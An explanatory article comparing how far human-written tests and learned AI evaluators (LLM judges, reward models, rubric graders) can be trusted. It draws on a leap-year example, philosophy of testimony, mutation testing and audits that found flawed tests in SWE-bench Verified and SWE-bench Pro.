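# How far learned evaluators of AI outputs can be trusted, compared with human-written tests

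## What tests and learned evaluators are

People who build AI systems have to check whether the code those systems write runs, whether their summaries are faithful, or whether an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) issued a refund. They can check a few dozen outputs by hand, but training and benchmarking produce far more, so they leave most of the grading to automatic graders, which come in two main kinds. A *test* is a program that runs or inspects an output and returns pass or fail by fixed, readable rules. A *learned evaluator* is a model that grades the output using its own judgement, most often a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

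Programmers have relied on tests for decades. They usually trust a test because someone who knew what the program should do wrote that down. A learned evaluator is instead trained on data, and whatever rule it uses to separate good outputs from bad ones lies in billions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand. How much trust it deserves is partly a question of principle and partly one that can be answered by counting its mistakes.

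### The parts of a test

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, divide every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and the *oracle*, which rules on whether that output is right or wrong. Their running example is a small function called isLeapYear, which should return true for leap years. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that years dividing by 100 also have to divide by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. A test can feed in 1900, run the function, collect the output and compare it with "false". That comparison is the oracle, and in code it takes one line:

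`assert isLeapYear(1900) == false`

Suppose a programmer or an LLM forgets the exception for century years and checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function gives the right answer for 2023 and 2024, so a tester who tried only those two years would pass it. It returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year, so a test of that year fails. The test can catch the mistake because the calendar rule fixes the right answer before anyone runs the code.

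For most programs, it is hard to find a reliable way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This is called the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but says nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Some programs are written because nobody has the answer. Engineers simulate airflow over a new wing, for example, because they don't already know how the air will flow. In other cases a person could work out the answer, but only slowly and at a cost. A specification (an explicit description of intended behaviour that people can inspect) would help, but Barr and colleagues note that specifications often don't exist and go out of date quickly when they do. Without one, a human tester has to check outputs one by one.

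Testers have found partial ways around this problem, but each can miss the error in the faulty leap-year function. They can assert a condition that every correct output must meet, such as that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. The function's wrong answer for 1900 meets this condition, because 1900 is divisible by 4. They can check a relation between runs, such as that the same year gives the same result twice, but the faulty function meets that condition too. They can also compare two programs that ought to agree, but the result depends on whether the second program is correct. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Excel took over this error from an older product, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two could share a system of dates. A tester who used Excel as the reference would pass the faulty function on 1900 and fail the correct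 one.

The Excel case also shows that people can disagree about what the right output is. 1900 was not a leap year in the Gregorian calendar, but treating it as one was intended behaviour for a programmer whose job was compatibility with Lotus files. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that each system has a single true oracle, because one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's.

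### Why learned evaluators spread

Somebody can write a rule for leap years, but it is much harder to write one for composing an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, a task from MT-Bench, which is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. Two excellent posts might not share a sentence. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the question set, describes writing a rule-based program to grade such answers as extremely hard. It also found the older metrics, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, ineffective. People can grade blog posts, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. A model can quickly apply the same instructions to any number of outputs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*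 (2026) describes the resulting practice, in which deployed services use an LLM judge where no test oracle exists.

The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden's work in 1978. The early landmark for LLM judges is the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the benchmark's questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with the human graders in 85% of cases on the first question of each pair, while the humans agreed with each other in 81%. When ties were included, and any verdict that flipped when the two answers changed places was counted as a tie, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans. The headline figure of "over 80%" did much to make the method respectable, but it measures shared preferences on chat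 answers. The study also described several biases in the judges.

### How a learned evaluator reaches a verdict

You and colleagues write the basic operation as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the output to grade, $C$ is everything else supplied with it (the task, the criteria, perhaps a model answer), $J$ is the judge and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. In practice $x$ and $C$ go into one prompt. The standard MT-Bench prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It then asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, which an ordinary program can pick out of the text. The prompt gives no weights. How much accuracy a lively answer may lack before a dull, correct one beats it depends on the judge's training.

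With that prompt, the judge gives a *pairwise* verdict. It sees two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. Comparing is often easier than scoring, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. *Single-output scoring* avoids this by having the judge grade one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift if a different judge model is used. Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against, which helps most in subjects like mathematics.

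*Rubric grading* breaks the overall impression into written criteria. In the scheme of *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge gives each criterion $k$ a verdict $a_k$ of 1 or 0, and a formula combines the verdicts using weights $w_k$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For example, a reply to a customer who wants a refund might be scored on three criteria: it states the amount (weight 3), gives a payment date (weight 2) and apologises (weight 1). A reply that does the first two but doesn't apologise scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it depends on a model's judgement of whether each criterion is met (1) or not (0). In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, a model also writes the criteria.

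A *reward model* has no need of written criteria. Developers train it on people's choices until it can give any response a number, and then commonly use that number as the signal for training another model. OpenAI's researchers set out an influential recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The model learned to give the preferred response $y_w$ a higher reward $r$ than the rejected response $y_l$, on the assumption that

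$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_w) - r(y_l))}}$$

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance that a human labeller prefers that response, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore stresses that a reward on its own is not the probability that an answer is correct. It summarises what the labellers liked, and in OpenAI's project the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that the preferences may now come from an AI instead of people, and some newer reward models write out a comparison in words, which makes them similar to an LLM judge.

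All these evaluators work from the material they are given, which can omit the decisive fact. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that finishes by announcing that it has booked a flight. The announcement doesn't show whether the reservation exists in the database. *Judges that use tools* can check. As described by You and colleagues, such a judge takes an action (opening a file, querying a database, running the code, searching the web), adds the result to its evidence, and repeats this until it reaches a verdict. Among 34 such judges whose tools they catalogued, running code and searching were the most common. When they compared five such judges on three benchmarks built mostly around preferences, the gains were uneven. Even when the evidence includes the result of a real test, the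 model still chooses what to examine and how to interpret it.

### Rubrics applied by models and tests written by models

The line between the two kinds of grader blurs in practice, and two mixtures matter especially.

In some evaluations, people write a rubric and a model applies it. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to LLM graders that use criteria defined by its product team, with people checking the graders from time to time. A rubric can be as readable as any test, but the model still has to interpret it. For example, one sample criterion in Anthropic's guide is "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration", and the model decides what counts as empathy in a particular conversation. Narrower questions leave the model less to decide. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses code wherever an objective check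 exists and keeps LLM judges for things like rendered scenes and animation previews. The judge answers specific questions about the image, many of them yes-or-no, and code adds up the answers.

The other mixture is a test program that a model writes. An LLM can read a function's documentation and write assertions to check the function. Grading then involves no model, and the program applies fixed rules and gives the same result each time. But if the LLM has the century rule wrong, it may write `assert isLeapYear(1900) == true`. This line is as readable and repeatable as the correct one, and it will fail every correct function. Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by the source of their authority because two assertions can look identical while one encodes a written specification and the other a model's guess.

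Larger systems combine these kinds of grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models draft the criteria, and fixed code checks the ones with a definite target, such as a date or a position in an image. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric judge that can run code before deciding whether a criterion is met. The language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was trained with rule-based checkers for code and logic, model-based checkers for science and mathematics, a pairwise reward model for open-ended answers and a rubric judge for research reports. One needs to know which part of such a system graded what before asking whether its grading can be trusted.

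### False acceptance and false rejection

Any grader that passes and fails outputs can go wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* passes an output that is wrong. A *false rejection* fails an output that is right. Suppose trusted experts have established that 60 of 100 outputs are right, and an automatic grader then marks all 100:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
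| Output is wrong | 10 (false acceptances) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The grader is correct on 84 outputs. It rejects 6 of the 60 right ones (10%) and accepts 10 of the 40 wrong ones (25%). Its overall pass rate of 64% is close to the true 60% only because the errors partly cancel. The probability that a passed output is right also depends on the system that produced the outputs. If a weaker system produces 100 outputs, of which only 20 are right, the same grader with the same error rates passes 18 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the outputs it passes are wrong.

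Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output and *complete* if it never rejects a correct one. In general, no oracle can be both, and tests and learned evaluators each make both kinds of error. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found tests that expected a script at a file path the task had never mentioned, so an agent could write a good script, save it elsewhere and fail. Zheng and colleagues found false acceptances when they gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it called a wrong answer correct. When they first had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and put its solution into the prompt as a reference, the failures dropped to 3. Models have become far better at mathematics since 2023, but the drop still shows that GPT-4 made some of these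 errors on problems it could solve when it did not see the wrong answers.

Scores and preferences need an extra step before these terms apply. With a score, someone has to choose a cutoff, and raising it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A pairwise verdict has no cutoff, and the better of the two answers may still be wrong. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4 compared two wrong answers to a simple logic puzzle about fruit prices. It called both accurate and picked the one it found clearer, though it solved the puzzle correctly when asked to solve it separately.

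## What trust in a human-written test rests on

Programmers often defend a test by pointing to its author, which combines several reasons for trusting it. The author knew what the program was supposed to do, turned that knowledge into a check, had nothing to gain if a wrong output passed, and can explain the check if somebody questions it. The code usually adds two more reasons, because other people can read it and it runs the same way each time. A test can have some of these properties without the others, and they guard against different mistakes.

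### The reasons taken separately

A test writer who doesn't know the requirement may expect the wrong value. A programmer who has never heard of the century rule, for example, will expect `true` for 1900. The test must also check the requirement and nothing else. An expert on calendars might compare the function's printed output with the words "not a leap year", and this test will fail a correct function that prints "false". The Terminal-Bench tests that expected a script at an unmentioned file path had a similar fault.

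A programmer with a stake in the result can weaken a test suite without writing anything false. To make isLeapYear pass, they can test 2023 and 2024 and leave out 1900, and a reviewer who reads those two tests will find both correct. An honest programmer can leave the same gap, for example by forgetting the century rule when writing both the function and its tests. A trustworthy test therefore needs an author who is disinterested and whose mistakes are independent of the program's mistakes. Having a second programmer write the tests doesn't ensure this independence, because both programmers may have learned the rule from the same faulty document.

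Being able to ask the author helps most when a test looks wrong. Someone who finds `assert isLeapYear(1900) == true` in a spreadsheet program can't tell whether the author made a mistake or wanted compatibility with Lotus 1-2-3. The author could settle the question in a minute, but so could a comment above the line, which will still be there after the author has left the company. It likewise doesn't matter to Mughal and Bilal who wrote a specification, and in one of their cases a model wrote it.

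A one-line test is easy to check by reading it. Dijkstra (1970) observed in *Notes on Structured Programming* that how well people can read a text depends heavily on its size, and that a theorem with ten pages of conditions is hardly a convenient tool. A person can read a test that sets up a database, starts four services and compares 2,000 lines of output, but it is hard to check that way.

Repeatability is worth having, but unchanged code doesn't guarantee it. For example, a test that asserts that the current year is not a leap year will pass throughout 2026 and 2027, then fail on 1 January 2028.

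### One assertion from four sources

Suppose that four projects each contain this line:

`assert isLeapYear(1900) == false`

Four projects contain the same leap-year test. In the first, a historian of calendars wrote it. In the second, a novice wrote it from a vague memory of something about centuries. In the third, someone ran the function, saw that it returned `false`, and pasted that in as the expected value. In the fourth, a script picked both the year and the expected answer at random.

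The comparison is the same in all four projects, so any given function passes all four tests or fails all four. The reader's reason to believe that `false` is the right answer differs between projects, but this matters only to a reader who doesn't already know the answer. Anyone who knows the Gregorian rule can confirm the line in a few seconds without relying on the author.

For a reader who doesn't know the rule, the source makes a large difference. Let $p$ be the reader's initial confidence that the function handles 1900 correctly, and $q$ the chance that the source supplies the right expected value. If the source's mistakes are unrelated to the function's, a pass changes the reader's confidence to

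$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

When $p = 0.5$, this equals $q$. To use invented figures, a pass raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 99% with a historian who gets such things right 99% of the time, and to 80% with a novice who is right 80% of the time. The random script is right half the time, so the reader's confidence stays at 50%. The formula doesn't apply to the pasted value, because that value is wrong exactly when the function is wrong. The function would pass either way, so the reader's confidence again stays at 50%.

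The pasted test is still useful because it will fail if a later edit breaks the function on 1900. Mughal and Bilal call such an oracle implementation-derived. It catches later changes but not a bug that is already present. In 17 of their 83 studies, the oracle relied mainly on the existing code or its tests, while in 35 it relied mainly on a description of intended behaviour. They rank these sources by how well they could justify a verdict, not by measured error rates, and concede that a well-validated program can be a better guide than a defective specification.

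The source also matters for tests that nobody has read yet, so a team that has read 20 of its 2,000 tests has good reason to care who wrote the rest. The historian will probably go on to test the year 2000, a century year that was a leap year. The novice may not know to test it. Pasting will record whatever the function returns for that year, and the random script will get about half its lines wrong.

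### Testimony and instruments

Philosophers have long argued over what justifies believing something on *testimony*, meaning because somebody said or wrote it. In an example from Wright (2014), *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, an astronomer notes in a diary that 25 January was too cloudy to see anything clearly, and months later another astronomer reads the entry and believes it. The expected value in a test is much like that diary entry. But a test is also a device that people run to get a reading, like a thermometer, and trust in a thermometer doesn't rest on honesty.

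The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the main dispute about testimony as one over when a hearer is justified in believing a speaker. Reductionists, following David Hume, require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable that don't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it.

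A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing next to nothing about the stranger, which is a problem for reductionists. Non-reductionists have trouble with a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which somebody sees aliens drop a notebook. It contains a report, in what appears to be English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be strange. An engineer who joins a project and inherits thousands of tests is roughly in the traveller's position. The random script's assertion is closer to the notebook, since it looks like a claim but there is no reason to think anybody meant it as one.

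Another of Lackey's cases suggests that the author of a test may not have to know the requirement. A creationist teacher who has read the textbooks tells a class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The teacher doesn't believe it, but the pupils seem to learn it from the teacher anyway. Similarly, a novice who correctly copies the leap-year rule from an encyclopedia, without understanding why it works, can write as good a test as the historian. The test's expected value has to derive from something that determines the right answer, and the author's own understanding is only one way to make that connection.

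Ernest Sosa's 2006 chapter *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* treats testimony as a kind of instrumental knowledge. In a passage that Wright quotes, Sosa calls language "a double-sided instrument serving both speaker and audience". On this account, a person who trusts a colleague's word and a person who trusts a fuel gauge both depend on the output being one that would not easily have come out that way if it were false. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, explains that the grounds for trusting an instrument are then inductive, so its user has more support for relying on it the more often it proves right. If Sosa is correct, a test's author matters only as one cause of the test's reliability.

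Wright thinks this leaves out that a speaker can have good grounds for a claim and pass them on by telling somebody, whereas a thermometer has no grounds to pass on. Others add that a speaker gives the hearer an assurance, a sort of guarantee. The usual objection to the assurance view involves an eavesdropper. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a bystander named Evelyn overhears. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, yet with the same background information she seems to have as good a reason as you to believe it. Most people who rely on a test are in Evelyn's position, because its author wrote it for a colleague or for nobody in particular.

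Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object to Sosa's account on different grounds. They argue that testimony is not reliable in general, because people say many false things, and that instruments become reliable only because people work on them. They cite Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, in which water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted the thermometers using theories about what might cause the discrepancy, kept the ones they judged best, and used those as the standard for the next generation. Two leap-year programs can likewise agree on 2023 and 2024 but disagree on 1900.

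The closest match to a test is probably an example of Elizabeth Fricker's, which Freiman and Miller also discuss. A traveller hears a departure time over an airport loudspeaker and then learns that the voice is automated. In Fricker's view the traveller has lost no reason to believe it, because the announcement still relays what is known. A test also relays somebody's knowledge by machine. A reader can take an expert's word on whether 1900 was a leap year, but the expert's knowledge of calendars doesn't establish whether the test, as an instrument, would catch a faulty program.

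### Trusting the people behind the code

Reading a test helps only if the computer runs what the reader sees. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how it might not. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary instructions that the machine runs. Thompson changed a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password he knew.

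Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change. But the C compiler is itself a C program, so the existing compiler builds each new one. Thompson therefore added a second change that made the compiler detect its own source and insert both changes while translating it. After building this compiler once, he could delete both changes from the source. The clean source would still produce a rigged compiler, which would still produce a rigged login program, with no trace in the source code of either.

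Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from code they have no reason to trust, and he suggested in the lecture's subtitle that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. A rigged compiler could undermine tests in a similar way, by making every assertion about leap years pass even though a reader of the test would see nothing wrong.

This limits what reading can establish, but it barely supports the idea that trust in a test rests on its author. The historian who wrote the leap-year test didn't write the compiler and would be fooled too. The people who built the tools are the ones who have to be trustworthy, and Thompson notes that the same attack could be placed in an assembler, a loader or the hardware's microcode. The attack also requires deliberate sabotage with a specific target. If a compiler made all assertions pass, anyone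 could find out by running a test on a function known to be wrong.

A targeted attack is harder to find, but David A. Wheeler later described a way to detect one in his doctoral dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final program with the suspect compiler bit by bit. Instead of trusting one group of people, the tester makes the weaker assumption that two separate groups didn't plant the same trick.

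### Checking a test without trusting its author

A good test passes correct programs and fails incorrect ones, and people can check both directly. To check the first, they run the test on a program they already have good reason to think is correct. Mughal and Bilal report that researchers often filter machine-written assertions this way, discarding any that don't compile or that fail on behaviour known to be correct.

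To check whether tests catch errors, testers use *mutation testing*. They make a small deliberate error in a copy of the program, called a mutant, and run the tests on it. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. Testers repeat this with many errors, and the share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*.

A correct isLeapYear returns the value of this expression, in which `year % 4` means the remainder after dividing the year by 4:

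`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

Suppose its tests cover 2024, 1900 and 2023. The table shows what the correct function and three mutants return, with wrong answers in bold. The last column is for a year the tests don't yet cover.

| Version | 2024 | 1900 | 2023 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | true | false | false | true |
| Checks only divisibility by 4 | true | **true** | false | true |
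| Drops divisibility by 4 | true | false | **true** | true |
| Drops the 400-year rule | true | false | false | **false** |

The three tests kill two of the three mutants. The version without the 400-year rule passes all of them because it is wrong only for years divisible by 400, and the tests include none. Adding `assert isLeapYear(2000) == true` kills it. Mutation testing found this gap without any information about who wrote the tests. Reading them one by one might not have revealed it, since all three are correct.

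Mutation testing is one measure of *test adequacy*, meaning whether a set of tests is thorough enough. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, is a cruder measure. This function fits on one line, so the 2024 test alone reaches 100% coverage, as would a test that called the function without asserting anything.

A perfect mutation score depends on which mutants the testers tried. If they change the 400 in the expression to 500, the function still passes all four tests (2024, 1900, 2023 and 2000), but it gives the wrong answer for 1600 and 2400. If they change the 400 to 16, no test can kill the mutant, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. The altered function is correct, and somebody has to work that out before counting the surviving mutant against the tests.

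A more serious limitation is that mutation testing takes the original program as its standard. Suppose a team starts with the faulty function that checks only divisibility by 4, and copies its answers into the tests, including `true` for 1900. If a mutant happened to restore the century rule, the copied test would fail it, and the mutation score would count this as a success. Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes, so the right answer for 1900 still has to come from the calendar rule or from somebody who knows it.

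Researchers who have LLMs write or act as oracles seldom use this check. In Mughal and Bilal's review, 13 of 83 studies used mutation analysis to see whether the oracle caught planted faults, while 52 compared it with an oracle already known to be right. Such a comparison can make a weak set of tests look better than it is. The tests of 2024, 1900 and 2023 match three of the historian's four lines, or 75%, but they don't check the 400-year rule. Weak or missing assertions were reported in 38 of the studies, and assertions strict enough to reject correct behaviour in 11, although how often researchers report a problem may not match how often it occurs.

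### What a pass leaves open

Four good tests of isLeapYear still cover only four years. As Dijkstra famously wrote, testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, in a machine at his university. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Testing a sample could leave whole classes of critical cases untested.

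Hillel Wayne points out an exception to this rule in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, trying every one of them proves it correct. Someone who needs isLeapYear only for the years 1 to 9999 can run all of them in a moment, but getting 9,999 correct answers to compare with is difficult, which is the oracle problem again.

Dijkstra's remedy was to use the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. This works well for leap years because the correct function depends only on remainders after division by 4, 100 and 400, which repeat every 400 years. Someone who has read the code can check any 400 consecutive years, 97 of them leap years, and know that the function is right for all the others. For someone who hasn't read it, the same 400 tests prove much less. The version with 500 in place of 400 makes no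 mistakes between 1601 and 2399, so it would pass on every year from 1901 to 2300.

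## How often human-written tests misjudge AI outputs

Tests that grade AI coding agents are harder to get right than a test of isLeapYear, which enforces one rule that anybody can look up. They check changes to large programs, and the requirement is often a few paragraphs that a user typed into a bug tracker. Much of the evidence on how accurate these tests are comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, and its successors.

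SWE-bench is built from issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, a developer had submitted a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, along with tests for it. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the change, and writes its own change, or *patch*. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never sees. The patch must pass both the tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the tests that already passed and should still pass.

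Developers who knew the code wrote these tests, and the projects accepted their work. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid fixes. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as *SWE-bench Verified*, which became a standard measure of new models.

### Correct patches that fail

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked any problem the engineers reported.

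The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't specify. The other flawed tasks (5.1%) had different problems.

One task with the first kind of flaw comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of software. A user filed an issue asking for pyreverse to read type hints, the notes in Python code that show what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports by name. The issue never mentions this function. If an agent gets every diagram right using a helper with another name, or no helper at all, Python will still stop with an error at the import line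 before any test has run.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy is an example of the second kind. The original pull request fixed three separate faults in a function called `nthroot_mod`, but the task description covers only one. Agents often fix that fault correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked those tasks because o3, a good model, kept failing them, and a good model can fail because a test rejects valid work. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500. That is a lower bound because the audit didn't examine the other 362, although tasks that o3 solved every time are less likely to have tests that reject correct patches.

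Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two LLM judges to estimate how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have *overspecified* tests. They showed the judges each task's description and tests, and asked whether the tests would pass every reasonable fix that a competent developer might write without seeing them. If both judges answered no, they counted the tests as overspecified. They first tried this on tasks that human audits or agents' results had already shown to be overspecified or fine, and the judges caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Across the whole benchmark, the judges flagged 23% of tasks, which is consistent with OpenAI's lower bound.

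Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They had an LLM loosen the flagged tests, and kept a new version only if it still failed on the unfixed code and passed on the developer's own fix. They ran the looser tests on 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, and 61% passed. Some of these patches may be wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When they forced the LLM to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and many of those they inspected had missed a related case. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of the 2,186 patches that deserved to pass.

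Some individual cases are clearer. In another pylint task, according to the issue, pylint was supposed to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The test required the system's cache directory instead. None of the 30 leading submissions passed this test, but all 30 passed after the LLM loosened it.

Overspecified tests lower some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that many companies train on, so tests like this can favour a model that was trained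 on the answer over one that has to work it out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### The replacement had similar faults

SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has longer tasks and covers several programming languages. It also gives agents a list of requirements and interfaces, so they are more likely to know which names the tests will use. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported.

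The audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, started with an automated filter that checked the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both could have missed broken ones.

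"Broken" here covers errors in both directions. Some tests were overspecified and could reject a correct patch, while others had low coverage and checked too little of what the task asked for, so an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. If about 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, then at least 10% of all tasks are broken ones that it passed. Some of those passes will be for incomplete work.

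One of the Pro tasks has the wrong expected values. The developers of a program called flipt added an operator meaning "is not one of" but gave it the same behaviour as "is one of". Their test contained the same mistake. It expected `false` for the check that 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, when the correct result is `true`. The developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark uses the earlier tests, so an agent that implements the operator properly will fail.

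Models did much of the work of finding these faults. OpenAI says they can now inspect tests, patches and edge cases at a depth that used to be too expensive. For the tasks the models' review had flagged, the engineers' categories overlapped with the models' 74% of the time. The engineers were harsher, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks.

### Wrong patches that pass

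Repeated failures by good models can reveal that a test is too strict. There is no similar sign when a test is too lenient, so someone has to show that a patch which passed it is wrong.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had an LLM write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran these on the developer's fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers reviewed cases where the results differed. In one task, from the seaborn plotting library, the issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test removes x and y values from the same rows. An agent's patch passed this test by dropping the missing values from each column separately. But if only an x value is missing, the columns end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error.

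The extra tests exposed such gaps in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed human review in 2024. The researchers also found faults in the program that reads the test results. In some Django logs, it mistook a line of description, such as "Regression for #9362", for the name of a test. Correcting the program changed 79 passes on SWE-bench Verified to failures. The tests didn't cause those errors, but anyone relying on the benchmark's verdicts would still have been misled.

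*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, found many more wrong patches. An LLM first wrote tests for code near each fix that the existing tests didn't reach. Then, borrowing from mutation testing, it wrote plausible but faulty patches that passed all the tests, and added new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

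Tests added afterwards can be overspecified too. The researchers found that their new tests required details of the developer's fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they corrected those tests before counting rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

Even some of the tests they kept are debatable. In the paper's main example, the issue is a request for Django to pass the database password to another program in a different way. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches don't. The new test uses a non-text password, such as an integer, and all 25 patches fail it. The paper counts these patches as wrong because the other program accepts only text. But the request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, and a reviewer looking for overspecified tests might well flag this one.

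*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies and audits, describes another project with the same difficulty, PatchDiff. Its researchers examined 877 passing patches from three agents. When they ran all the developers' tests, instead of only those the benchmark uses, 68 patches failed. Automatically generated tests then found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developer's fix. The researchers inspected 77 of those by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

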